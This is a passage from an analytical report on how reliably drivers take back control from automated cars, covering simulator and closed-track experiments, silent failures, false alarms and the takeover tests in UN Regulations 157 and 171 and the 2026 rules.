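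An experiment by Feldhütter and others, which Liang and colleagues discuss in the first Delft paper, gave fatigued and alert drivers the same 5 seconds to take over. The fatigued drivers braked harder, chose worse paths around the hazard and were more likely to crash.

In an ordinary session with many takeovers, a driver is both more practised and more tired by the tenth takeover than at the start. If practice shortens takeover time by half a second and fatigue lengthens it by the same amount, the average will not change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that repetition has no effect. Separating the two effects requires different groups of drivers. One group could face its first takeover after two minutes of automation and another after forty, while two more groups face a takeover at the same points but have already done several.

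### Planned exits and sudden failures

An automated car may issue a takeover request because it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, or because part of the system has failed. Yao compared the two in a simulator. The automation stayed on for a while after the request when the car was reaching its limits, but switched off at once when the system failed. Drivers responded significantly faster to the sudden failure, but they generally steered worse. A researcher who measured only takeover time would have concluded that drivers coped better with the failure.

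The two situations also differed in how much time drivers had, so we can't tell from Yao's comparison whether the kind of failure itself mattered. In a second experiment, Yao had the car slow down automatically after the request. Takeover time did not change significantly, but drivers braked better and had more time left before reaching the hazard. This is a good reason to test the driver and the car's fallback together, since a few seconds of automatic braking can compensate for a driver who is slow to take over.

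Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, examined whether drivers respond better when they can see a failure coming. The simulated car had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and drivers were supposed to monitor it, so it was closer to Level 2. Some failures came with cues outside the car that the automation might not cope, and others had none. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better when there were cues. An experiment that uses only visible roadworks or crashed cars is therefore likely to overestimate how well drivers would cope with an invisible fault on an empty road.

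Researchers also have to decide what the simulated car does when the driver doesn't respond. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that handled this differently. In one, with 37 participants and time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, the car stopped driving itself when the time ran out. In the other, with 29 participants, it braked automatically a short distance before the hazard, and the software recorded the driver's reaction time as −2. An analyst has to count that −2 as a failed takeover, because deleting it would remove the worst possible result and averaging it in would treat a missing response as an extremely fast one.

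### Advance warnings and reliability displays

A car that is becoming uncertain can ask the driver to watch the road before it asks for a takeover. This monitoring request works like the first stage of a two-stage warning, in which an early signal gets the driver's attention and a later one calls for action. If the early signal comes too soon, drivers may go back to what they were doing. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe in the first Delft paper, drivers preferred a 7-second interval between the signals and paid more attention to their other task when the interval was 9 seconds.

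Another option is to continuously display how reliable the automation is. Hopkins compared such a display with a simple takeover request given 6 seconds before the failure. Drivers did better with either than with neither. When there were cues outside the car, they also appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the display than with the request.

This is encouraging, but such displays are harder to build for a real car than for a simulator. In a simulator, the researcher decides when the automation will fail and can program the display to match. A real car has to estimate its own reliability, partly from the sensors that may be at fault. If its camera system misclassifies a white lorry as bright sky, the confidence estimate may still be high, and the driver would then see a reassuring display and get no takeover request. A fair test would include failures that the display doesn't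 show, and drops in displayed reliability when nothing is wrong.

Wang and colleagues added a peppermint scent to the audible takeover request. In one condition, a hidden panel signaled the experimenter to release the scent at the same moment as the alarm, and 8 of 13 drivers later said they had smelled it. In another, the signal came 3 seconds before the alarm, but only 2 of 8 drivers reported smelling anything. The earlier scent was meant to give these drivers 3 more seconds of warning, but most of them probably got no extra warning. Testers therefore need evidence that drivers noticed the cue, especially when the signal is unfamiliar.

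Fog and heavy rain would be a harder test of all these warnings, because they can impair the car's sensors and the driver's view at the same time. A driver who could look up and see the obstacle in clear weather may have to trust the takeover request in fog without being able to check it.

Sun and colleagues have a mathematical way of representing poor perception by the driver. They built a simulated driver who sees a vehicle at true distance *r* as if it were at *r* + *ε*, where *ε* is a random error with a standard deviation of

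σ(*r*) = min(√(σ<sub>0</sub>² + (*kr*)²), σ<sub>max</sub>).

Here σ<sub>0</sub> is the error at close range, *k* controls how quickly the error grows with distance, and σ<sub>max</sub> is a ceiling of at most 5 metres. The simulated driver also acts with a delay of up to 2 seconds and is wary of objects that grow quickly in view. The model estimates these limits from half a second of real driving and predicts the next 3 seconds. It doesn't require the cause of a driver's misjudged distances as an input, so in principle it could be useful in fog, although Sun and colleagues designed it for the confusion just after a takeover.

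### When every request is genuine

In the Delft experiment, and in those by Sun and Wang and their colleagues, a real obstacle prompted every takeover request. Each Delft driver heard nine requests during the session, all of them correct. Repetition in a typical takeover experiment therefore gives drivers good reason to trust the car. In a real car with oversensitive sensors, repetition could instead produce the cry-wolf effect that Manzey and colleagues found in their simulated chemical plant.

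Researchers could vary the share of false alarms without making sessions much longer. In a session with nine requests, the first eight could be false, and researchers could use the ninth to measure how drivers respond when an emergency is finally real. With 32 requests per driver, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, making one request in ten genuine would still give about 130 real events across 41 drivers. A second group would need to receive the same number of requests, all genuine, so that researchers could separate lost trust from fatigue.

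False alarms are also an issue for systems that monitor the driver after a takeover. Sun and colleagues want their model to detect that a driver is about to crash so that the car can help. In the sample of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the full model gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5% of cases, compared with 41.5% for a version without the human limits and 22% for a simple projection of each vehicle's current speed and direction. The full model gave at least 2 seconds' warning in 58.5% of cases.

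This is a hit rate, and a sample of only collisions can't provide a false-alarm rate. If the model also gave a warning in 10% of safe takeovers, roughly three-quarters of its warnings would be correct in the experiment, where about 27% of takeovers ended in a collision. At the same rates, fewer than 1 warning in 100 would be correct on real roads if only 1 takeover in 1,000 ended in a collision.

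## False alarms and missing warnings in real cars

Researchers can also test takeovers in a real car on a closed track, where the driver feels the car move and a safety driver can step in. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, and Dresden University of Technology (TU Dresden) have run two such experiments at the Lausitzring, a racetrack in eastern Germany. Both included false alarms and silent failures, which most simulator experiments leave out.

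### A stop sign, a drift and a swerve

DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022) describes the first experiment, with 36 drivers aged 19 to 48. The car drove itself, at up to 50 km/h, on a route it had been taught. A safety driver could brake if necessary, and an experimenter in the back pressed a button at set points to trigger each event.

After several uneventful laps, every driver experienced one false alarm and three silent failures. In the silent failures, the car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly towards the opposite lane, or swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. One group only had to watch and intervene when necessary, while the other did a visually demanding task on a tablet fixed inside the car. A takeover succeeded if the driver made the right manoeuvre before the point of a potential collision.

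| | Drivers who only watched | Drivers with the tablet task |
|---|---|---|
| Failed after the false alarm | 0% | 0% |
| Failed in the easiest silent failure | 24% | 58% |
| Failed in the hardest silent failure | 61% | 89% |

Every driver took over after the false alarm, but each heard only one. The cry-wolf effect develops with repeated exposure, so this result doesn't show that false alarms are harmless.

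The stop sign was the hardest event for the drivers who only watched, and over 30% of them also failed to stop the drift. By elimination, the swerve was their easiest, with 24% failing. This is probably because people feel a sudden swerve even when they are looking elsewhere, but feel nothing when a car fails to slow down for a stop sign. A simulator that doesn't move would remove much of this advantage.

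DEKRA reports that the tablet roughly doubled unsuccessful takeovers "in all scenarios", while TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) reports that it cut successful ones to about half. DEKRA's version can't be right for the stop sign, where 61% of takeovers failed without the tablet, because doubling that would give 122%. The highest failure rate with the tablet, 89%, is only about one and a half times 61%.

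Averaged over the three silent failures, however, both summaries are roughly right. If 33% of the watching drivers failed to stop the drift, their average failure rate was about 39%. The tablet group's average must lie between 68% and 79%, depending on the middle scenario, for which neither organisation gives a figure. The tablet group therefore failed between 1.7 and 2 times as often as the watching drivers, and succeeded between 35% and 52% as often. TU Dresden's wording is safer, though it may understate how much worse the tablet group did.

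These rates are also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, 61% is 11 of 18 drivers, which is consistent with a true failure rate of about 36% to 83%. Each driver also met four events in one drive, so at most the first came as a complete surprise.

### A hidden driver with a joystick

In the second experiment, the car only appeared to drive itself. In this kind of test, called a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden or disguised person drives the car. Researchers can then study how people use a system that doesn't exist yet, and can make it fail when they choose.

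DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports on a study of 49 people aged 18 to 56, none of whom had used a highly automated car before. A trained safety driver steered with a joystick from the passenger seat, and a half-height partition hid the driver's hands. The drive lasted 40 minutes, and participants could do what they liked during it, such as read a book or answer emails.

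After several uneventful laps, some participants got a takeover request for no apparent reason. The others got one with a "sensor malfunction" message on the display. A few minutes later, without any warning, the safety driver let the car drift slowly into the oncoming lane.

When the request was clear, participants had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average. Four people never tried to take manual control. The silent drift went much worse:

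- Nobody took over safely and in time.
- Six people took over late, with the car already partly in the oncoming lane, but just avoided leaving their own lane completely.
- Forty took over too late or didn't react at all.

That accounts for 46 of the 49 participants. If any entry into the oncoming lane counts as a failure, none of the 46 overrode the car successfully, and the true success rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. If the six late takeovers count as successes, the observed rate is 13%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 26%. Even if the three missing participants had also succeeded, it would be only 18%.

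Each of these people experienced the silent drift only once, without practice, so the result is better evidence of how people react to surprise than the 513 practised takeovers in the Delft simulator.

The result casts more doubt on using drivers as a backup than on the drivers themselves. German law allows the driver of a Level 3 car to look away from the road but also expects them to notice when conditions no longer suit the automation. These participants were doing what a Level 3 driver may do, and almost none of them noticed the failure in time. A manufacturer should therefore assume that a Level 3 driver will rarely notice a silent steering failure, and design the car to detect it.

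DEKRA's participants could not have prevented every possible drift. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* grades such failures by how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. For a steady drift, the time until the car crosses the lane line is

*T* = *d* / *v*,

where *d* is the distance from the car's side to the line and *v* is its sideways speed. A car 0.8 metres from the line and drifting at 0.2 metres per second crosses it in 4 seconds. A driver who noticed at once but took 5.1 seconds to get their hands on the wheel would be too late. If the drift were half as fast, the driver would have 8 seconds, but the movement would also be harder to notice. DEKRA's account gives neither the distance nor the speed, so a car that drifts differently could produce a different success rate.

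A joystick also produces the drift without the fault that would normally cause it. In a car whose camera had lost track of the lane markings, the steering might hesitate or the lane display might flicker before the drift began, and an attentive driver could use either as a cue. The "sensor malfunction" request had the same limitation, because every sensor was working and only the message was unusual.

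### Whether the first alarm changed the result

The silent drift always came after the false alarm or the malfunction message. This order could have affected the drivers in opposite ways.

The false alarm may have made drivers more watchful. DEKRA used eye-tracking glasses to measure the share of time people spent looking at the traffic and the parts of the car relevant to driving. That share rose from 35% to about 44% after the false alarm, and people spent less time on their side activity. The malfunction message had a similar effect. If the first event made people watch the road more, drivers who had never had an alarm would have been even less likely to catch the drift.

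But the first event also showed drivers that the car requests a takeover when something is wrong. Drivers who had just received a clear request had a reason to expect another, and may have waited for one as the car left its lane. Trust fell somewhat overall but did not differ significantly between the two groups afterwards, even though a false alarm could have made drivers distrust the car's warnings.

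Separating these effects would require a third group that experienced the drift after the same length of drive but without an earlier alarm. That group would also help explain why people looked at the road and controls more after the drift, when they did so 54% of the time. Everybody had been in the car longer by then, so some of the increase could have come from boredom with the book or the emails.

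Of the 46 drivers, 40 failed, so the first event helped few drivers, if any. The experiment shows that drivers like these are unreliable in this situation, whether the fixed order of events helped or hurt them. The fixed order would be a more serious problem if half the drivers had succeeded, because we couldn't tell whether an earlier alarm was responsible.

Varying the conditions doesn't fully prevent drivers from anticipating failures either. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studied partly automated driving in which the car silently headed for a side collision with a motorcycle. A Latin square varied the motorcycle's position so that drivers couldn't learn where to look. But the automation failed in every automated trial, and drivers had instructions to intervene when it behaved unsafely, so, like the Delft drivers, they soon had good reason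 to expect the next event. The Lausitzring drivers, by contrast, had a fixed sequence but only one silent failure.

### Roadworks on a Swedish test track

Results were far better on a test track in Sweden. In *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo studied whether a period of automation makes people drive worse after they take over. They tested 17 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving.

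The participants followed a robot-controlled car at up to about 70 km/h. When the automation was on, a second driver steered from the back seat while the participant played a game on a tablet. The participants knew about the person in the back seat, but the researchers had described this person as a safety driver.

Each participant drove four times through an imitation road-work zone made of cones. The first pass was for practice and the second was a manual-driving baseline. The other two followed 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation, in an order that varied between participants. Before each of these two passes, the car sounded a tone, tightened the seat belt and displayed a message. The driver then had 6 seconds to switch off the automation by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

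All the drivers switched the automation off well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They took 2.91 seconds on average after the short period of automation and 3.53 seconds after the long one. They started steering around the cones slightly earlier than in the manual baseline.

The average may have been longer after 14 minutes of automation because four of the 17 drivers released the buttons too soon and had to try again, not because the automation had made people slow to respond. Without those four, the average was 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers absorbed in the game had clicked the buttons out of habit instead of holding them. This fault in the mechanism only appears when an ordinary person uses it. In an emergency with less time, those drivers could have believed they were in control while the automation was still on.

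The after-effects of automation were also mild. The highest accelerations were about 1.2 to 1.3 times those in manual driving, compared with 1.7 to 3 times in two earlier simulator studies. Those studies measured acceleration somewhat differently, so the comparison is approximate. On the track, accelerations after automation stayed well below the level of an evasive manoeuvre.

### Two reasons for the better result

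One possible reason is that drivers in a real car could feel it accelerate and turn, and felt normal resistance in the steering wheel, which gave them better information for controlling it. Simulators imitate these sensations imperfectly or leave them out. Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish relative validity, where a simulator correctly shows which of two conditions is worse, from absolute validity, where its numbers are also right. Driving simulators tend to have relative but not absolute validity, which seriously limits their use for estimating override reliability.

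The best direct evidence cited is a comparison by Eriksson and others, in which drivers took 1.4 seconds longer to take over in a simulator than on the road. That difference is about half the 2.72-second average takeover time in the meta-analysis of 129 studies. However, drivers in the comparison faced no hazard after taking over, so simulator and road times may differ by a different amount when drivers have to avoid something.

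The other possible reason is the timing of the request. In the earlier simulator studies, the alarm sounded just as the obstacle appeared. On the track, it sounded 5 to 7 seconds before the lead car moved aside and revealed the cones, and 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. All but three drivers had put their hands on the wheel and turned off the automation before there was anything to avoid, and those three were late only after the long period.

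Comparing takeovers with manual driving can easily be unfair if the takeover request and the obstacle come together. Someone who is already driving can steer as soon as the obstacle appears, while someone who has been playing a game must first put their hands on the wheel and find the pedals. Part of the apparent damage to driving skill is then the time needed to get ready.

Pipkorn and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because the earlier simulator studies differed from theirs in both setting and request timing. An experiment could separate them by testing early and late requests both on a track and in a simulator. If late requests caused equally bad driving in both settings, timing would explain the result better than the simulator would. Pipkorn and colleagues propose a similar experiment, which would use the same procedure in both settings and give drivers time to get ready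 before the hazard appears.

Practice could also explain some of the earlier steering after automation. Unlike the drivers in two of the simulator studies, these drivers had seen the cones before. The manual baseline was always their second pass and the drives after automation were their third and fourth, so they may have known the route through the cones better by then.

None of the 17 drivers crashed, but with a sample this small, the true share of drivers who would crash could still be as high as about 16%. The study is better evidence that drivers can handle a planned, early handover at moderate speed than that they can handle an emergency.

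### What happens on public roads

Researchers cannot responsibly let a participant drift into oncoming traffic, so public-road studies concentrate on announced takeovers that involve no hazard. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* used a Volvo with the hidden driver's steering wheel and pedals in the middle of the back seat. Participants could see that driver's head and shoulders, and the researchers told them that this person was supervising the automation and would intervene only if needed.

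That story makes the method possible, but it may also change how people behave. A participant who believes a professional is watching has less reason to watch the road or grab the wheel. The safety driver in DEKRA's first experiment may have had the same effect. Asking participants about this effect afterwards would help, much as researchers who study pilots ask them whether an event was surprising.

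*Coordination of Takeover Maneuvers in Highly Automated Driving Considering Driver Availability* describes another hidden-driver experiment, in which people reacted slightly more slowly after side activities and their stress rose markedly after takeovers. At the Lausitzring, by contrast, the silent drift had no major effect on heart rate variability, which DEKRA attributes partly to people noticing the drift very late or not at all. Testers therefore can't treat a steady heart rate as a sign of a good takeover, because the driver may have missed the problem.

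In a more recent road study, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a hidden-driver car in real traffic jams. They asked the assessors to think aloud as they supervised the car and responded to takeover requests. The assessors drive more than 20,000 kilometres a year and train other examiners. Like the test pilots in aircraft certification, they are well placed to spot what is confusing about a system, but eight experts are not enough to establish how often ordinary drivers would fail.

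In a study on German motorways that Pipkorn and colleagues discuss, all the drivers took over safely and stabilised the car within 5 seconds. But a driver could steady the car in time without having looked around properly. A test that ended when the steering settled would record a success even if the driver had missed a motorcycle in the next lane.

Silent failures remain harder to study outside a simulator. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examined displays meant to help drivers anticipate what an automated car will do, and varied the lighting and how visible the hazard was. The model fitted to the results suggested that the displays could help people take over by improving their understanding of the situation. It would be hard to vary these conditions so systematically on a real road, but nobody yet knows whether the displays would help as much in a real car.

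### Which way a test is wrong

The evidence doesn't show that a real car is a stricter test than a simulator. Eriksson's drivers responded faster on the road than in the simulator, and the Swedish drivers coped better on the track than earlier simulator studies would suggest, although almost everyone failed at the Lausitzring.

Most of that contrast comes from what the car did, since one group had an early warning and the other had none. But the announced requests also produced quite different results. Most of the Swedish drivers had their hands on the wheel within 2 seconds, while DEKRA's participants took 5.1 seconds on average. Both groups were in real cars on closed tracks. The Swedish drivers had practised the handover, felt the seat belt tighten and were using a tablet mounted on the dashboard, while DEKRA's participants were new to automated driving and may have been holding a book.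 These details seem to matter at least as much as whether the road is real.

People can also perform worse in a real-car test than they would on an ordinary road. They may leave a problem to the safety driver, or worry less about entering the oncoming lane because they are on a closed circuit. Other features of the test make them perform better, such as knowing that researchers are watching. The combined effect could be in either direction, so making the test more realistic in one respect won't necessarily bring the overall result closer to how people perform on an ordinary road.

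An error of about a second in takeover time can greatly change the estimated share of drivers who respond too late. Suppose takeover times in a simulator follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 4.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. About 9% of drivers would exceed a 7-second budget. If every driver were 1.4 seconds faster in a real car, 3.5% would exceed it. A manufacturer that relied on the simulator would overestimate failures by a factor of more than two and might reject an adequate design.

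That correction would be safe only if someone had measured it for the same kind of driver, request and hazard. Eriksson's 1.4 seconds comes from announced takeovers, so subtracting it isn't valid for silent failures, where a driver may never notice that the car is drifting.

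## Approval tests for automated lane keeping and driver assistance

Regulators set the tests that a car must pass before a manufacturer can sell it. Many countries apply *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) to cars that keep their lane and speed without constant supervision. Its first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h on roads where opposing traffic is physically separated and pedestrians and cyclists are banned.

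While the system is on, the car has to handle every situation itself, including failures. The driver can override the system at any time and must stay available to take over.

### From a detected problem to a safe stop

Some takeover requests follow from planned events, such as a motorway exit. The car must make such a request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings count as unplanned events, and for these, as for failures, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The sequence then runs as follows:

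1. At 0 seconds, the car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It keeps driving, and shuts off any film or game on its own screens.
2. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more insistent and must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary.
3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
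4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until the next engine start.

The driver can end the sequence at any point by taking over.

The car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. Severe failures include the loss of an essential component, such as an electronic control unit, and faults that would also affect manual driving, such as brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The car may then no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim for a safe handover. The failure of one sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else also makes the system unsafe, so the driver normally gets the full 10 seconds to take over.

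Those 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must give the driver to respond, but a hazard may be much less than 10 seconds away. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and another 160 metres braking at 4 m/s², so a request before a motorway exit has to come at least 520 metres ahead if the car holds its speed while it waits. The minimum sensor range required at that speed is only 150 metres, which the car covers in just over 4 seconds. If a stationary lorry comes into view at that distance, the car has to stop by itself, which takes about 130 metres at 5 m/s², the braking rate behind the regulation's minimum sensor ranges.

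The sequence also starts only when the car detects the problem. The regulation requires continuous self-checks, and says that a single misperception without a fault "should not induce hazardous event". But if a camera misreads the lane and passes its own check, the car neither issues a takeover request nor makes a safe stop. The driver is then in the same position as the people at the Lausitzring whose car drifted into the oncoming lane without alerting them.

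### How the car decides that a driver is ready

The car has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected two of them in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning, and after 15 more seconds it must make a takeover request. With another 10 seconds before the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, a driver who loses consciousness could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. The car is still driving itself during this time, which makes the delay less dangerous, provided that nothing else has failed.

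After a takeover request, the system may switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and appears attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors counts as attentive. This test is better than checking only for hands on the wheel, but a driver can look at the road without understanding what is wrong.

Regulation 157 also requires protection against switching the system off by accident, for example by requiring a long press or two simultaneous presses. Four drivers on the Swedish test track let go of such buttons too soon, which an engineer in an approval test would be unlikely to do.

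The car may even weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This is sensible when the sensors are right. But if they wrongly show a vehicle in the next lane, the car could resist a driver who is steering around a real obstacle, much as the automation worked against the 737 MAX pilots. To find out whether drivers could cope, engineers would have to test a false detection combined with a real need to steer.

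### What the approval tests include

An approval authority examines the system through a safety audit, track tests and drives on public roads. Staff of the authority or its testing organisation carry out the physical tests or watch the manufacturer do so.

| | Injected failures | Human actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety audit | A simulated fault in at least one component, but never in several at once | Overriding the system |
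| Track tests | Testers may induce errors to check the response to failures | Taking over, ignoring a request, leaving the seat, unfastening the seat belt |
| Public-road tests | None, because the car must be free of faults | Overriding with the wheel, accelerator and brake |

In the audit, the authority reviews the manufacturer's hazard analysis and spot-checks some of the hazards. To simulate a fault, testers feed the rest of the system the signals that a broken component would produce. Simulating a sensor fault this way is a better test than Boeing's, because the false reading can spread through the car and trigger the warnings it would cause on the road. But the regulation lets testers choose any component, so they don't have to test a sensor. It also forbids checking simultaneous failures, although one patch of ice could block both a camera and a radar. The manufacturer has to document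 its protective measures against dust, water and ice, but no test has to include a blocked sensor.

Most of the track tests examine the car's own driving. The car must stop for a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, follow a vehicle that brakes hard, and cope with another that cuts in. It must also avoid emergency braking for a manhole lid or a small branch, which tests how the car, not the driver, responds to false alarms. Testers must also verify that a failure produces a takeover request and, simply by having someone leave a request unanswered, that the car then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

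The road tests can last up to 16 hours if the required conditions don't arise sooner. They must include overriding the car with each of the main controls, but roadworks, tunnels and the end of a motorway, where a real takeover request is likely, are only recommended. The "naïve" participants required by the regulation are other people on the road rather than the driver. The regulation also recommends testing at least ten times how the car responds to another vehicle merging in heavy traffic, but it has no equivalent recommendation for repeated takeover requests.

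None of the tests requires untrained drivers, repeated takeover requests or conflicting warnings. The audit mentions testing with "real end users" only as one validation method a manufacturer might use. Manufacturers have to declare which warnings take priority, but they don't have to show that drivers understand several at once. The regulation sets no minimum share of drivers who take over correctly and no maximum share of requests that are unnecessary. The tests can show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how reliably drivers override the system.

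### When the driver has to supervise throughout

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 driver assistance systems. These systems rely on the driver to notice problems that the car misses, so one might expect stricter tests of human performance than for automated lane keeping.

The original version, in force since September 2024, focuses on whether the driver is paying attention. Above 10 km/h, the car must ask a driver who looks away for 5 seconds to look back at the road. If this doesn't work, the car must add a sound or vibration within 3 seconds, and within another 5 seconds it must tell the driver to take direct control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must start an automatic safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the first escalation. The whole sequence can take 18 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels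 650 metres.

A similar sequence applies when drivers take their hands off the wheel. The first request must come after 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that they are watching the road.

Under Regulation 171, a look back at the road can count as renewed attention after 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer may need to require longer depending on the situation. In 200 milliseconds a driver can see a car ahead but probably can't judge whether it is braking. The manufacturer must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. The regulation states that these monitoring systems can't directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere.

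Testers must check that the car detects an inattentive driver and gives the right warnings. They must also check that the driver can control the car in some situations where the system reaches its limits, such as when an object is hard to detect. This comes closer to a test of human override than most of the lane keeping tests do, but the regulation doesn't specify who should drive, how many drivers should take part or how many must succeed. Manufacturers must allow for the driver's reaction time, but the regulation gives no figure for it.

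The system must also detect and respond to failures such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. The manufacturer and the authority agree on how to test this. The audit again requires a simulated fault in at least one component but excludes simultaneous faults in several components. The road drives use a fault-free car.

In the track tests of how the car responds to other road users, the driver may not correct the steering, so the result reflects only the system. Each basic test takes two runs, plus a third if one of them fails, and the car needs two successes. A system that succeeds 70% of the time would pass with a probability of 0.7² × (3 − 2 × 0.7), or about 78%. Much depends on the manufacturers' own evidence, because they must separately document success in at least 90% of the corresponding tests, but there is no such target for human performance.

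The system must become unavailable for the rest of the drive after more than one automatic stop for an unresponsive driver. This rule deals with the worst cases, but it doesn't show whether an attentive driver's response declines after many warnings.

### Whether a safe stop can replace a reliable driver

The best defence of leaving drivers out of the approval tests is that a Level 3 car doesn't depend on them completely, because it can stop automatically if they don't respond. In DEKRA's hidden-driver experiment, four of 49 people never tried to take manual control after a clear request. Suppose the same share of real drivers failed to respond, and that one automatic stop in 1,000 (an invented figure) led to a crash. About one request in 12,000 would then lead to such a crash. Without the automatic stop, as many as one request in 12 could end in a crash. With it, drivers don't have to be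 almost perfectly reliable, although twice as many unresponsive drivers would still mean twice as many stops.

In the terms of the nuclear formula, the safe stop protects only against a driver running out of time, not against a driver taking the wrong action. If a startled driver grabs the wheel, glances at the road and swerves into the next lane, the automation may switch off because the takeover appears to have succeeded. Emergency braking and stability control would still be available. A more insistent warning could reduce the number of automatic stops but increase the number of hasty takeovers, so testers would need to count both.

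Stopping can also transfer the risk to people in other vehicles. Regulation 157 requires the car to choose the least risky place to stop. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. But if the car can't change lanes safely, it stops where it is. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 180 metres to stop. In thick fog, that driver may not see the stationary car in time, and fog is one of the conditions likely to have caused the takeover request.

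The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) compared the original 60 km/h rules with two tests of its own. To pass the monitoring test, a car had to drive safely without a person watching it. This meant obeying traffic rules, avoiding collisions that a careful driver could avoid, showing consideration for others, not causing a collision by its position, and recognising the limits of its operating conditions. To pass the control test, it had to handle speed and steering without human control.

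On most points, the government reasoned that the UN rules already required the right behaviour or that the systems were designed to provide it. For instance, it wrote that the rules required a car to detect when it was outside its operating conditions. That is a reasonable way to assess a regulation, but it isn't evidence that any particular car can detect this when a sensor fails.

The government accepted that a car stopping in its lane endangers vehicles behind it. To reduce the risk, it proposed legally requiring drivers to respond to takeover requests. Drivers who didn't respond might breach motorway rules. The government considered this requirement compatible with calling the car self-driving.

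A legal duty may discourage people from sleeping or climbing into the back seat, but it can't help someone who has fallen ill or make a confused driver understand the road any faster. The proposal also brings back some of the reliance on the driver that the automatic stop was meant to remove. The case for the automatic stop was stronger at 60 km/h, when the surrounding traffic would often be slow too, than it is at 130 km/h. At the higher speed, a manufacturer should have to show how often its cars would stop in a live lane, which requires estimating how often drivers fail to respond.

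### The rules adopted in 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body behind these rules, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, which each participating country has to implement through its own regulatory process, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). The Council of the EU reports that amendments to the lane keeping and driver assistance regulations were on the same meeting's agenda, so the current requirements may differ in detail from the 2023 and 2024 texts.

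The new rules depend less on fixed tests. Before the vote, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer could include a trial in which unprepared drivers face a false sensor reading, and an authority could reject a safety case that relied on drivers but lacked such evidence. But if neither considers the trial necessary, flexible rules could lead to less testing with human drivers.

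Much may depend on how authorities interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that in September 2026 a UN working party was due to receive a revised draft of guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA called the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

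The new UN regulation includes a criterion based on whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving, according to an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs. This gaze criterion has the same weakness as the one in the older rules.

The change is clearer in the rules on simulation. The lane keeping regulation lets manufacturers use simulation in the safety audit if they show that its results match physical tests, but simulation can't replace the track and road tests. The driver assistance regulation adds detailed recommendations for judging a simulation's credibility, including its accuracy, data quality and fitness for purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the 2026 global technical regulation requires virtual testing alongside track and real-world tests.

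Simulation would let engineers test thousands of combinations of sensor faults, including the simultaneous failures that the older audits exclude. It is much less useful for predicting what a driver will do. Engineers can either put people in a driving simulator, which has the limitations already seen in experiments, or program a model of a driver. A simulation that correctly predicts braking distances may still be wrong about how long a surprised driver takes to look up from a book, so manufacturers need to validate the human part of the simulation separately.

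Monitoring after sale could supply some of the missing human data. Cars approved under the lane keeping regulation must already record each takeover request, its general cause, how the driver switched the system off and whether a minimal risk manoeuvre began. An authority could use records from enough cars to calculate how often drivers fail to respond on real roads, including to their first request. The regulation only requires timestamps to the nearest second, which is too coarse to compare warnings that differ by a few tenths of a second. The records would also omit silent failures, because a car that doesn't detect a problem doesn't issue a takeover request.

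## Remote assistance for robotaxis when many cars call at once

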